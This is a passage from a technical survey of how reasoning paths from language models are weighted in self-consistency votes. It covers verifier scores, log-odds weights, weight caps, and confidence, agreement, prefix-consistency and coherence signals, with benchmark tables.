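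A systematic bias in the scorer affects every path that makes the same mistake. If a question is easy to misread in a particular way and the scorer doesn't detect the misreading, each path that makes it gets a high score, and drawing more paths adds more of these high-scoring errors. The damage is greatest when wrong paths agree on the same answer, and *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that written reasoning makes wrong answers less varied.

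The usual argument for using raw scores as weights assumes that they are accurate probabilities. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the weighted vote as a form of importance sampling, a standard method for using a sample from one group to learn about another. If each score is the probability that a path is correct, weighting by score lets a sample of all the model's paths represent its correct paths. The answer with the largest total score is then the most common answer among the correct paths. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues add that learned verifiers can be poorly calibrated.

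Even scores that are well calibrated over a whole benchmark can let a wrong answer win the vote. Suppose one in ten of the paths scored 0.9 is wrong, as good calibration requires. With the same calibration, those wrong paths could appear singly on many different questions, where the vote dilutes them, or make up all the support for a popular wrong answer on a few questions, where the vote can fail.

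If answers can earn partial credit, a weighted vote can choose a worse answer even when every score is exactly right. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) proved in *Best-of-Majority* that in some such cases the error stays substantial however many paths the vote draws. For example, if 20% of paths give a perfect answer scored 1 and 50% give a half-right answer scored 0.5, the half-right answer wins by 0.25 to 0.20. This can't happen when every answer is either right or wrong and the wrong ones get a weight of zero.

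### The best weights in theory

Raw scores are convenient weights, but there is no general reason why a path scored 0.8 should count exactly twice as much as one scored 0.4. In *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, first posted in October 2025, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out what the weights should be by looking for the answer that makes the observed answers and scores most probable.

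Suppose a question has $m$ candidate answers, all equally likely to be true before anyone looks at the paths. The model gives the true answer with probability $q$ and each particular wrong answer with probability $(1-q)/(m-1)$. Let $f_1(s)$ be how often a correct path gets score $s$, and $f_0(s)$ how often a wrong path does. If $a$ is the true answer, then every path ending in $a$ is correct and every other path is wrong. The logarithm of the probability of all the evidence is then

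$$\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}\bigl[\log q+\log f_1(s_i)\bigr]+\sum_{i:\,a_i\neq a}\Bigl[\log\frac{1-q}{m-1}+\log f_0(s_i)\Bigr]$$

This expression involves all the paths, including those that don't support $a$. To simplify it, Kuang and colleagues subtract what the total would be if every path were wrong, which is the same number for every candidate answer and so can't affect which one wins. The paths that don't end in $a$ cancel out. Each path that does end in $a$ contributes

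$$w_i=\log\frac{f_1(s_i)}{f_0(s_i)}+\log\frac{q\,(m-1)}{1-q}$$

The best rule is therefore a weighted vote, in which each path's weight is the sum of two terms. The first is the log-likelihood ratio of the path's score, which is positive if the score is more common among correct paths than wrong ones. The second depends on $q$, the reliability of the generator (the model that writes the paths). With $q=0.9$ and five candidate answers, the second term is 3.58, so a score twice as common among wrong paths as among correct ones lowers the weight only from 3.58 to 2.89, and the vote is close to a plain count. With $q=0.1$, the second term is −0.81, and a path needs a fairly good score to help its answer at all.

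If the scores are calibrated and the generator is equally reliable on every question, the two terms reduce to

$$w_i=\log\frac{s_i}{1-s_i}+\log(m-1)$$

The first part is the log-odds of the score. With two candidate answers, the second part is zero, so only the log-odds remain. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that log-odds weights are best when independent experts vote on a two-way question and each expert's accuracy is known.

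The derivation makes strong assumptions. Given the true answer, each path must be independent of the others, and each score must depend only on its own path. The formula also assumes that all wrong paths have the same distribution of scores and that wrong answers are spread evenly over the alternatives. The popular, overrated wrong answer that defeats raw weights violates the last two assumptions. If a question has twelve candidate answers and the model is right 45% of the time, then under the formula each wrong answer should appear on 5% of the paths. When one appears on 30%, the formula counts the agreement as strong evidence that the answer is correct.

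Log-odds weights can then do worse than raw scores. Suppose again that 45% of paths are correct and score 0.55, and that the wrong paths score 0.9. With raw weights, the wrong answer needs more than 27.5% of the paths to win. With plain log-odds weights, it needs only 4.1%, because a score of 0.55 is close to even odds and so gets very little weight.

### Why a bad path can count against its answer

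Kuang and colleagues' formula gives a path a negative weight when a path with that answer and score would be more likely to appear if the answer were false than if it were true. In the simplified version with calibrated scores, the weight is zero at $s=1/m$ (0.2 with five candidates), so a path counts against its answer when it is less likely to be right than a random guess among the candidates.

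Raw weights can't count a poor path against its answer, because every path adds to its answer's total. A hundred paths scored 0.05 give their answer a total of 5, enough to beat five paths scored 0.95, which total 4.75. Under the simplified formula with five candidates, each of the hundred paths gets a weight of −1.56 and each of the five gets 4.33. The answer with the poor paths then loses by a wide margin, and more paths like them would lower its total further.

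The formula probably overstates the certainty here, since a hundred similar paths aren't a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Wrong scores can also hurt a correct answer. If a scorer gives low scores to an unusual but correct method, every path that uses the method now lowers the correct answer's total, and more sampling makes that worse.

### Tests on 35 pairs of models

Kuang and colleagues tested this with five generators and seven PRMs, which makes 35 pairs. They compared three ways of estimating the best weights from a set of questions with known answers. The most direct fits smooth curves to the scores of correct and wrong paths and puts them into the theorem's formula, with an estimate of $q$ for each new question. The other two have a single adjustable number, an offset $b$:

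$$w=\log\frac{s}{1-s}-\log\frac{b}{1-b}\qquad\text{or}\qquad w=s-b$$

In both, a path with a score below $b$ counts against its answer. Kuang and colleagues chose the $b$ that gave the most accurate vote on the known questions. For the linear weights, they allowed $b$ to be negative, which would have made every weight positive. The best value was still above zero for all five generators, which supports using negative weights.

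The table gives accuracy with 32 paths per question on problems from the MATH training set, averaged over the five generators, for the five PRMs with detailed results.

| PRM | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Raw weights | Log-odds with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 52.7 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 61.8 | 57.1 | 60.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 58.3 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
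| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 58.9 | 57.1 | 59.7 | 61.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 65.3 | 59.2 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

Log-odds weights scored highest with all five PRMs, but beat raw weights by only 0.2 points with the first. Best-of-N beat raw weights with two PRMs and did worse than the majority vote with one. The majority vote doesn't use a PRM, so its different figure in the last row suggests that the PRM in that row scored a partly different set of paths. Some of the PRMs may also have trained on these questions, which would make their scores look better here than on new questions.

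On MATH500, a separate set of 500 problems, the gains were smaller. With 112 paths per question, log-odds weights beat raw weights by 2.4 points for Qwen-PRM-7B and by 0.3 to 0.7 points for three other PRMs, but lost by 0.1 points for Qwen-PRM800K-7B. The test part had about 300 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Averaged over all 35 pairs, log-odds weights passed the accuracy of raw weights while using about 37.1% of the computation on MATH and 21.3% on MATH500. The saving was larger on MATH500, even though the gains in accuracy were smaller there. The savings look more dramatic than the gains in accuracy because additional paths barely help a raw-weighted vote once it has dozens, so a slightly more accurate method can match it with far fewer. Kuang and colleagues estimate that the savings would offset the computation spent on the 100 calibration questions for MATH500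 after about 127 queries.

They also tried other subjects, using one generator and one PRM with 16 paths per question. Average accuracy over eleven subjects was 57.0% for best-of-N, 54.6% for the majority vote, 57.7% for raw weights and 58.8% for log-odds weights. When they chose the offset on one subject and tested it on the others, log-odds weights still averaged 58.2%, against 57.6% for raw weights. The rule also works with scores that don't come from a PRM, but the gain is smaller. With the generator's own P(True) as the score, log-odds weights reached 62.0% on MATH500, against 61.3% for both raw weights and the majority vote.

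The direct estimate of the theorem's formula usually did worse than the one-number formulas. With Qwen-PRM-7B on MATH, for example, it scored 60.2%, below even raw weights. Kuang and colleagues found that the best weights vary greatly from question to question, and that for most PRMs their estimate of $q$ was off by more than 0.2 on average. They trained a model to predict the right weights for each question, but the model didn't generalize.

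A simulation supports this explanation. It replaced the PRM with artificial scores, drawn from one distribution for correct paths and another for wrong ones, with both distributions the same on every question. The direct estimate then became the best practical method at 57.1%, compared with 55.8% for log-odds weights with an offset and 54.9% for raw weights. So following the theorem works well when its assumptions hold, but real PRMs don't score every question in the same way.

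### How much one path can count

Weights that use the scores better also make the vote more sensitive to them. Under raw weights, a path scored 0.9999 counts as much as 1.25 paths scored 0.8, which is the most any score up to 1 can count for. Under log-odds weights with no offset, it counts as much as 6.6 such paths, because its log-odds are 9.21 and those of 0.8 are 1.39. (An offset of $b=0.5$ is the same as none.) The table shows how many paths scored 0.8 a single high-scoring path is worth.

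| Score of the path | Raw weights | Log-odds, no offset | Log-odds, $b=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.13 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 1.24 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| 0.9999 | 1.25 | 6.6 | 15.5 |
| 0.999999 | 1.25 | 10.0 | 24.1 |

A higher offset gives the top path more influence, because it removes most of the weight from a path scored 0.8 but only a little from one scored 0.9999. The log-odds also have no upper limit. To a user, 0.9999 and 0.999999 both mean "almost certain", and a trained scorer may have no good basis for telling them apart, but the second counts about one and a half times as much.

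In a small pool, one path can decide the result. Suppose six paths scored 0.8 give the correct answer and one path scored 0.9999 gives a wrong one. Raw weights favor the correct answer by 4.8 to 1.0, but log-odds weights with no offset favor the wrong one by 9.2 to 8.3. In a large pool, a wrong answer can win only if many paths repeat it. If 60% of paths are correct and score 0.8, a wrong answer whose paths all score 0.9999 would need 48% of all paths to win under raw weights, but only 40% remain. Under log-odds weights with no offset, it would need just over 9%.

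Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, found that a single path could outweigh all the others in a vote. They drew 100 paths per question on 500 MATH problems from two versions of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. In one test, they weighted each path by its probability raised to the fourth power. A path twice as probable as another then counts 16 times as much, and whole paths can differ in probability by far more than a factor of two, so the vote became close to best-of-N. For the version without instruction tuning, accuracy collapsed. The most accurate weighting they tried on the same paths used the model's own verdict on each answer.

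### When the calibration paths are not typical

A weight based on the likelihood ratio is right only for paths like the ones used to estimate it. Suppose that among ordinary paths, 10% of the correct ones score above 0.999 and only 0.1% of the wrong ones do. The likelihood ratio for a score in this range is 100, and its logarithm is 4.6. Now suppose that some process selects or trains for high scores, so that 10% of the wrong paths reach this range too. A score in this range is then no longer evidence of correctness, and its log-likelihood ratio should be zero, but the vote still adds 4.6 for every such path. Because the scorer hasn't changed, the scores don't show that the weight is now wrong.

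The estimate is also weakest where the weights are largest. If a calibration set has 3,000 wrong paths and none scores above 0.999, the true rate of such scores among wrong paths could be as high as 0.1% or a thousand times lower. A formula that used the observed rate of zero would give these scores infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich discuss the same problem with experts, where someone who has answered every test question correctly gets an infinite log-odds weight, even if the test had only one question. When there is little evidence about each expert, Berend and Kontorovich use the estimated accuracy minus one half as the weight, which cannot exceed 0.5.

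### Capping the weight

The simplest protection is to set a maximum weight. Statisticians have studied a similar rule since 1965, when Peter Huber asked how to choose between two explanations of data when a small part of it may be corrupt. The usual method multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the observations, but *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) points out that one ratio near zero or infinity can ruin the product. Huber clipped each ratio, replacing any value outside a lower and an upper limit with the nearer limit. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, explain that this gives the best possible worst-case performance if the limits fit the amount of corruption.

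A cap at the log-odds of 0.95 would limit each path's weight in the vote to 2.94. A path scored 0.9999 would then count as about 2.1 paths scored 0.8, instead of 6.6. In the example where 60% of paths are correct and score 0.8, the share of paths a wrong answer needs to win would rise from 9% to 28%.

The cap can keep the vote from following a single path that deserves near-certainty. Suppose a scorer's 0.9999 is accurate, and one path with that score supports one of two possible answers, while three paths scored 0.8 support the other. If the paths are independent, the odds favor the first answer by 9,999 to 64, or about 156 to 1. With log-odds weights, the first answer wins by 9.2 to 4.2. With the cap, the single path counts only 2.9, so the second answer wins by 4.2 to 2.9, though it is almost certainly wrong. The second answer also wins with raw weights, by 2.4 to 1.0. Berend and Kontorovich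 note this drawback of their bounded weights, which can't take advantage of a single highly competent expert.

The cap is also hard to set. Vallinayagam and colleagues proved that for some pairs of explanations, slightly overestimating the corruption greatly increases how much data the test needs. Slightly underestimating it can make the test no better than a coin toss, even with unlimited data. Their results concern a choice between two explanations with independent observations, so they apply to votes among reasoning paths only by analogy. But a system that votes among paths usually has no estimate of how many have misleading scores.

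A cap limits only extreme scores. In the example with shares of 45% and 30%, the wrong paths score 0.9, so a cap at 0.95 changes nothing. The wrong answer wins there because the scorer moderately overrates a large group of paths.

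## Do agreement, confidence, coherence and faithfulness track correctness?

To avoid needing a trained verifier, many systems score paths on properties other than correctness: agreement between paths, the model's confidence in the text it generated, coherence between steps, or whether the steps reflect how the model reached its answer. A wrong path can score well on any of these.

A score helps a vote only if it separates right paths from wrong ones on the same question. Suppose every path on an easy question scores 0.9 and every path on a hard question scores 0.3. Across the two questions, high scores go with correct answers. Within each question, though, all the weights are equal, so the weighted vote returns the same answer as a plain count. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, therefore compare scores only within questions. They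 use the AUROC, the probability that a random correct path scores above a random wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance. Good calibration is no substitute for this separation. Iwase and colleagues point out that in experiments by Taubenfeld and colleagues, the best-calibrated measure of confidence improved the vote least.

### Agreement among wrong answers

The agreement score of an answer is the share of paths that reach it. A majority vote already picks the answer with the highest share. Weighting each answer's count by its share ranks answers by their squared counts, so the same answer wins. Whether agreement tracks correctness depends on the assumption behind the vote, that mistaken paths scatter across different answers while correct paths converge.

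Althoubi tested this assumption in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, using two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. These models have a setting that turns long reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one cannot show what reasoning does, because the two also differ in training data and much else. With reasoning off, the Qwen3 models still wrote about 1,400 tokens per problem, compared with 6,300 with it on. Althoubi drew eight paths on each of 1,171 problems from both models in each mode, and from four other models for comparison.

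For a problem with $n$ wrong paths, of which $n_a$ give the particular wrong answer $a$, the measure is

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

$C$ is the chance that two wrong paths, picked at random, give the same answer. If six paths are wrong, and four give one answer and two give another, $C$ is 14/30, or 47%. The table shows the average of $C$ over problems with at least two wrong paths.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
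|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 37.9% | 50.9% | 29.7% | 48.7% |
| AIME | 14.1% | 26.3% | 9.6% | 19.3% |
| AMC | 21.8% | 25.3% | 16.3% | 59.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 65.0% | 77.1% | 60.9% | 74.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60.1% | 74.8% | 59.0% | 77.1% |

Wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, the smaller model gave 522 distinct answers without reasoning and 339 with it. GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests with the same choices in both modes, so on those tests reasoning must have moved wrong paths toward the same options.

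A model that reasons gets fewer problems wrong, and the ones it misses may be those with a tempting wrong answer. To check this, Althoubi compared only problems on which both modes produced at least two wrong paths. The difference remained in all nine comparisons with enough problems. The tenth, AMC with the larger model, had only seven such problems, so its rise from 16% to 59% is weak evidence. Many of the individual differences could be due to chance, and the ten comparisons come from only two models, but their consistency makes the overall effect fairly convincing.

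Reasoning also reduced the number of problems where the spread of wrong answers could affect the vote. When most paths are correct, the vote succeeds however the errors are spread. The share of problems with at most three correct paths out of eight fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, and fell in all ten comparisons. These shares include problems with no correct path, which no vote can get right, so the spread could change the result on an even smaller share.

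These effects oppose each other. On MATH-500, going from one path to eight raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the four others. But the reasoning models had less room to improve, and both groups gained about a quarter of the possible improvement. On problems where only one to three paths were correct, voting still gave the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The lower rate for reasoning models is what one would expect if their errors had become more concentrated, but Althoubi had too few such problems to rule out chance.

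### Confident agreement on a wrong answer

Althoubi discusses these results alongside three studies of what happens when agreement misleads. Althoubi reports that *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found that majority voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of GPQA-Diamond questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for a second model. Voting does this whenever a wrong answer is the most common one. If 30% of paths are right and 45% share a wrong answer, a single path is right 30% of the time, but a vote over many paths almost never is. Average accuracy can still rise because voting helps on the remaining questions.

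Bahuguna tried three ways to identify the questions where voting would hurt that take little computation, and all failed. Paths that disagreed with the majority were as confident in their answers as paths that agreed with it, with a median margin at the answer token of 20.52 natural-log units, a probability ratio of about 800 million to one. Althoubi suggests that agreement failed as a warning because reasoning concentrates errors. This can be only part of the explanation, since agreement failed with Qwen2.5-7B, which is not a reasoning model.

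Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) drew 50 samples per question, about 265,000 in all, and found only a weak to moderate correlation between agreement and correctness. When more than 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA-Diamond question agreed, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time. Some of the agreement came from an option's position in the list rather than its content. In one test, shuffling the options reduced the majority answer's accuracy from 50% to 29%. The 48% is a rough figure because the runs came from students on a graduate course who had not logged exact model versions. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models.

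Errors are hardest to notice when every sample agrees on them. Tan and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples per question and tested a detector that flags answers whose meanings vary. According to Althoubi, the detector's AUROC was 88% for errors that varied between samples and 46% for errors that did not. When every sample gives the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to detect and no correct answer for a vote to select.

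Across questions, agreement is still informative. For the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning on, it separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 91.8% on MATH-500 and 80.5% on the other benchmarks. With reasoning off, the figures were slightly higher, at 95.2% and 86.9%. On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses limit how well any such signal can do. With accuracy $a$ and chance rate $c$, a model that either knows the answer or guesses evenly knows a fraction $K=(a-c)/(1-c)$ of the answers. The highest possible AUROC is then

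$$\frac{K}{a}+\frac{(1-K)\,c}{2a}$$

because no signal from the model can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, was right on 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond questions, each with four options. Under this assumption, more than half of its correct answers were guesses and the limit is 73.5%. Its agreement reached 60.5%.

### How a model's confidence becomes a score

Measures of confidence look inside each path, at the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. Kang and colleagues' self-certainty draws on the whole vocabulary. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use a shorter calculation over the $k$ most likely tokens at each position:

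$$C_t=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_t(j)$$

The value rises when the model strongly favors one token, because this leaves less probability for the others, and the minus sign turns their large negative logarithms into large positive terms. The favored token itself adds little, since its logarithm is close to zero. With $k=2$, an even split between two tokens gives 0.69, while a split of 0.99 to 0.01 gives 2.31. A high value shows how strongly the model favored certain next tokens, not whether the text is true, so a model that assigns high probability to a false claim can write a wrong path with high confidence throughout.

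Averaging confidence over a whole path can hide a short stretch of low confidence. Fu and colleagues' method, DeepConf, therefore also averages confidence over a sliding window of about 2,000 tokens. It scores a path by its least confident window, the least confident tenth of its windows, or its last 2,048 tokens, and weights the path's vote by that score. An optional filter keeps only the most confident 10% or 90% of paths before the vote.

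The best-known result is for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. With 512 paths per problem, the majority vote scored 97.0%. Keeping only the 10% of paths with the most confident endings and weighting their votes raised this to 99.9%. Another version of the method stops a path as soon as its confidence falls below a threshold, which is set from 16 complete paths on the same question. This version scored 97.9% on the same problems and used 84.7% fewer tokens than the majority vote.

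Fu and colleagues also report results for weighting without any filter, so the effect of weighting can be separated from that of filtering. Across 23 combinations of model and benchmark, again with 512 paths, the plain majority vote averaged 83.0%.

| Part of the path that sets its confidence | Weighting only | Top 10% of paths, then weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| First tenth | 83.0% | 81.9% |
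| Last 2,048 tokens | 83.2% | 84.5% |
| Least confident window | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Lowest tenth of windows | 83.0% | 84.0% |

Weighting alone did almost nothing, probably because the confidence scores were too similar to outweigh the vote counts. The improvement came from the filter, which removes 90% of the paths from the vote. With fewer paths voting, the result depends more on the scores being right. When Fu and colleagues filtered by whole-path confidence, DeepSeek-8B's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 84.3% on problems from HMMT, a student mathematics tournament, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 92.9% to 80.3% on the same problems. Qwen3-8B's fell from 82.6% to 74.0% on AIME 2025. Each set has only 30 problems, so the GPT-OSS-120B drop amounts to about four problems. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to problems on which the most confident paths share a wrong answer.

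### Do 280 null results contradict the gains?

Althoubi also tested whether confidence could improve the vote, with much more negative results. He tried seven ways of weighting votes. Six used a single signal each, from families that included answer probability, token entropy, path length, agreement and hedging words, and the seventh used a learned combination of all six. Across eight models and five benchmarks, this made 280 comparisons with the majority vote. None showed a significant improvement after he corrected for the number of tests.

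The tests had little chance of finding a significant difference. With 280 comparisons, the strongest result needs a p-value below about 0.00018. In an exact test on the problems where the two votes have different outcomes, reaching that threshold takes at least 13 wins and no losses. The average comparison had only 3.6 such problems. One of the seven methods, weighting by agreement, could not change the winner.

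The weighted vote and the majority vote had the same outcome on 98.5% of 65,576 problem-method pairs. On the remaining 1,010, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the majority vote was right on the other 43.7%, weighting raised overall accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. This gain is uncertain because the seven methods voted on the same paths and would often have won or lost on the same problems.

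Fu and colleagues' averages for weighting alone show gains of the same size, between 0 and 0.2 points, so the two studies agree on weighting without filtering. Althoubi acknowledges that he did not test filtering. With his eight paths, keeping the top 10% would have left a single path and turned the vote into best-of-N. He also used neither self-certainty nor DeepConf's local measures. His results are therefore evidence against mild reweighting of a small pool, but they provide little evidence about strict filtering of a large one.

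The P(True) vote of Taubenfeld and colleagues, which they call confidence-informed self-consistency, is harder to reconcile with Althoubi's results. With ten paths, close to Althoubi's eight, it matched a majority vote among 18.6 paths. Their formula can turn small differences in confidence into large differences in weight, which may partly explain the contrast. The gain in accuracy may also have been small, as it was for Kuang and colleagues despite their large savings.

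### Confidence that rises along the path

Weighting without a filter can work if the weights differ enough. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, noticed that confidence tends to rise between the beginning and end of a correct path, and to rise less or even fall along a wrong one. They take the average confidence in the last tenth of a path, subtract the average in the first tenth, and call the difference $\Delta C_i$. With $\bar C_i$ for the average over the whole path and $n_a$ for the number of paths giving answer $a$, the answer's total is

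$$R(a)=n_a^{\,\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}\left(\bar C_i+\beta\,\Delta C_i\right)$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is an ordinary weighted vote. Wang, Liu and colleagues use $\alpha=0.5$, so an answer with four times as many paths has only twice the advantage.

The tests covered four models and four sets of competition problems, with 512 paths per problem. Accuracy averaged 69.2% for the majority vote and 69.8% for a vote weighted by average confidence. Adding the rise in confidence while keeping $\alpha=1$ brought it to 72.9%, the same as DeepConf with its filter. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.5 then raised it to 74.6%. Removing the subtraction, so that only confidence at the end counted, lowered the average to 70.2%, which suggests that the rise itself carries information.

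A smaller $\alpha$ also gives wrong scores more influence on the result. In the earlier example with shares of 45% and 30%, the wrong answer would win if its average score were 1.22 times the correct answer's, instead of 1.5 times.

The method also needs some labeled questions, because the best value of $\beta$ depends on the model. Wang, Liu and colleagues used $\beta = 10$ for two models and $\beta = 3$ for the other two. They left out Qwen3 because its training had controlled the spread of its token probabilities, which disturbs the pattern. They explain the pattern by arguing that training rewards many different beginnings that lead to one correct ending, so the model becomes surest near the end. This assumes that wrong paths converge less strongly than correct ones. When a model tends to give one particular wrong answer, wrong paths may also converge, and their confidence could rise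 in the same way.

### Regenerating the end of a path

Iwase and colleagues' prefix consistency method weights answers without using token probabilities. It cuts a reasoning path after 75% of its tokens, has the model generate the rest again, and checks whether the answer is the same. An answer that appears both times gets a weight of 1. If the two answers differ, each gets 1/2, or 1/8 in the version that cubes the weights.

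Correct answers came back more often than wrong ones for all five models on all four benchmarks. With GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, a difficult set of science problems, correct answers came back 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3%. With Nemotron2-9B, a smaller Nvidia model, the rates on the same problems were closer, at 45.0% for correct answers and 37.5% for wrong ones.

Write $r_C$ and $r_W$ for the rates at which correct and wrong answers return, and suppose a question has only two possible answers. Each pair of differing answers adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out. If a share $\pi$ of the original paths is correct, the correct answer therefore wins in a large vote when

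$$\pi r_C>(1-\pi)r_W,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \pi>\frac{r_W}{r_C+r_W}$$

With GPT-OSS-120B's rates, the correct answer would need just over 25% of the paths to win, compared with more than 50% in a majority vote. With Nemotron2-9B's rates, it would need 45%.

These thresholds are probably too optimistic for the questions that matter most. Correct answers recur less often on harder questions, while the rate for wrong answers changes little. That rate is also an average that includes rare slips, which are unlikely to be repeated. To win a vote, the correct answer has to beat the most common wrong answer, which may recur much more often than the average. When the model rewrites the last quarter of a path, any mistake in the first three-quarters remains and can carry over into the new ending. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, wrong answers recurred 61.7% of the time.

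Prefix consistency still had the highest AUROC within questions in 15 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The table compares it with three confidence measures. "Science" stands for FrontierScience-Olympiad, and Ministral3-14B is a model from Mistral.

| Score | GPT-OSS-120B, science | GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | Ministral3-14B, science | Ministral3-14B, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix consistency | 71.9% | 66.9% | 65.2% | 75.6% |
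| Self-certainty | 57.0% | 64.1% | 31.8% | 40.8% |
| DeepConf, end of path | 56.5% | 70.3% | 34.9% | 42.1% |
| P(True) | 56.8% | 55.1% | 46.9% | 44.1% |

For Ministral, self-certainty was much worse than chance at telling correct paths from wrong ones. On the science problems, a wrong path scored higher than a correct one about two times in three, so weighting votes by self-certainty favors the wrong paths. For GPT-OSS-120B, DeepConf's confidence measure worked fairly well on AIME but was nearly uninformative on the harder science problems, where majority voting most needs improvement.

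The vote weighted by prefix consistency came within 1% of the majority vote's full gain over a single path while using a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, even counting those for the new endings. The largest reduction was 21-fold. The weighting helped little or not at all with Nemotron3-30B on the two benchmarks where a single path already came close to the majority vote's best accuracy.

### When the same signal points the other way

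Althoubi fitted a formula that combined six signals to predict correctness. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the probability of the answer token counted in favor of correctness with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. A weight in a combined formula can change sign because of the other signals, so this doesn't prove that the probability reverses on its own. Althoubi's interpretation is plausible, though. He suggests that the earlier steps of a long path have already settled the answer by the time the path reaches it, so a high probability for the answer token is weak evidence that those steps were right.

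Path length can also stand in for confidence. Short paths were more often correct on mathematics problems, and on AMC the AUROC of length across questions reached 96.5% for one model. Much of this may reflect question difficulty, because hard problems take longer to work through, and knowing that a question is hard doesn't help a vote choose among its answers. Length also weakened more than the other signals when Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to other benchmarks.

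Counting hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 80.7% for the smaller Qwen3 model on MATH-500, but the AUROC fell to 47.4% once Althoubi removed the effect of length. Longer paths contain more of every common word, so the hedge count seems to have predicted correctness only through length. Combining all six signals was no better than using agreement alone on the four benchmarks not used to fit the combination.

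### Scoring how well the steps hang together

A reasoning path can be coherent and faithful but still wrong, for example when a model misreads the question and then works carefully from the misreading. An unfaithful path can also end in a correct answer, as when a model recalls the answer and invents a derivation for it.

The simplest measures of coherence count shared words. *Reasoning Aware Self-Consistency* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the number of words each step shares with the previous one by the number of distinct words in the two steps together. If two steps contain ten distinct words between them and share six, the overlap is 0.6. A wrong step that repeats the previous step's words can therefore score higher than a correct step that introduces new ones.

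This overlap is one of the scorer's ten features. Others include the path's length, its number of steps, its overlap with the question, whether it contains an admission of a mistake, and whether its answer has appeared before. A small classifier, trained on whether answers were correct, turns the features into a score from 0 to 1. The system draws paths until five have scored at least 0.5, then takes a weighted vote among those five.

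With Wan and colleagues' method, GPT-4 needed an average of 4.6 paths on mathematics questions to match the 87.5% accuracy of a majority vote among 40. Most of that saving comes from stopping early, since a rival method that ignores the reasoning and stops once the answers show a clear majority needed 5.9 paths for 87.3%. The scorer made more difference with GPT-3.5 Turbo, where Wan and colleagues' method needed 6.6 paths for 69.4% and the rival needed 12.5 for 67.6%. These results don't separate the effect of the coherence features from that of the scorer's other features.

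Another approach has a language model check each step against a list of requirements. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) shows why this is needed with a solution to a problem about concert tickets. The solution reaches the correct total of $476, although one step is irrelevant, another contradicts an earlier step and a third contains an arithmetic error. In the paper's method, the model judges several times whether a step is relevant and whether it contradicts earlier steps, and these judgments are averaged. For arithmetic, the model extracts the calculation and a program runs it. The step scores are combined with a geometric mean, so one very bad step sharply lowers the whole path's score. The final score also includes perplexity, which has twice the weight of each of the other checks.

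In the main test, Falcon-40B, an open model of the time, generated 40 reasoning paths per question and graded them itself. The table shows the accuracy of a single path chosen in each of three ways, for five of the nine datasets.

| Dataset | Random path | Most probable path | Top-scored path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29.2% | 40.5% | 45.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 47.9% | 48.8% | 56.8% |
| StrategyQA | 56.0% | 60.9% | 57.2% |
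| Coin flips | 58.7% | 72.8% | 64.0% |
| Last letters | 15.7% | 45.0% | 41.6% |

In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting*, the full score beat a random path on all nine datasets. It beat perplexity alone on six, so on the other three the additional checks made the choice worse. The paper describes its requirements as necessary for sound reasoning but not sufficient. A path that sets up the wrong equation and solves it correctly can pass every check.

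The more recent *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) measures coherence by meaning instead of wording. The method represents the meaning of each step as a list of numbers, averages these lists over the path, and finds the step furthest from the average. A path that goes off topic gets a low score, but an algebra mistake may not lower the score if the path stays on topic.

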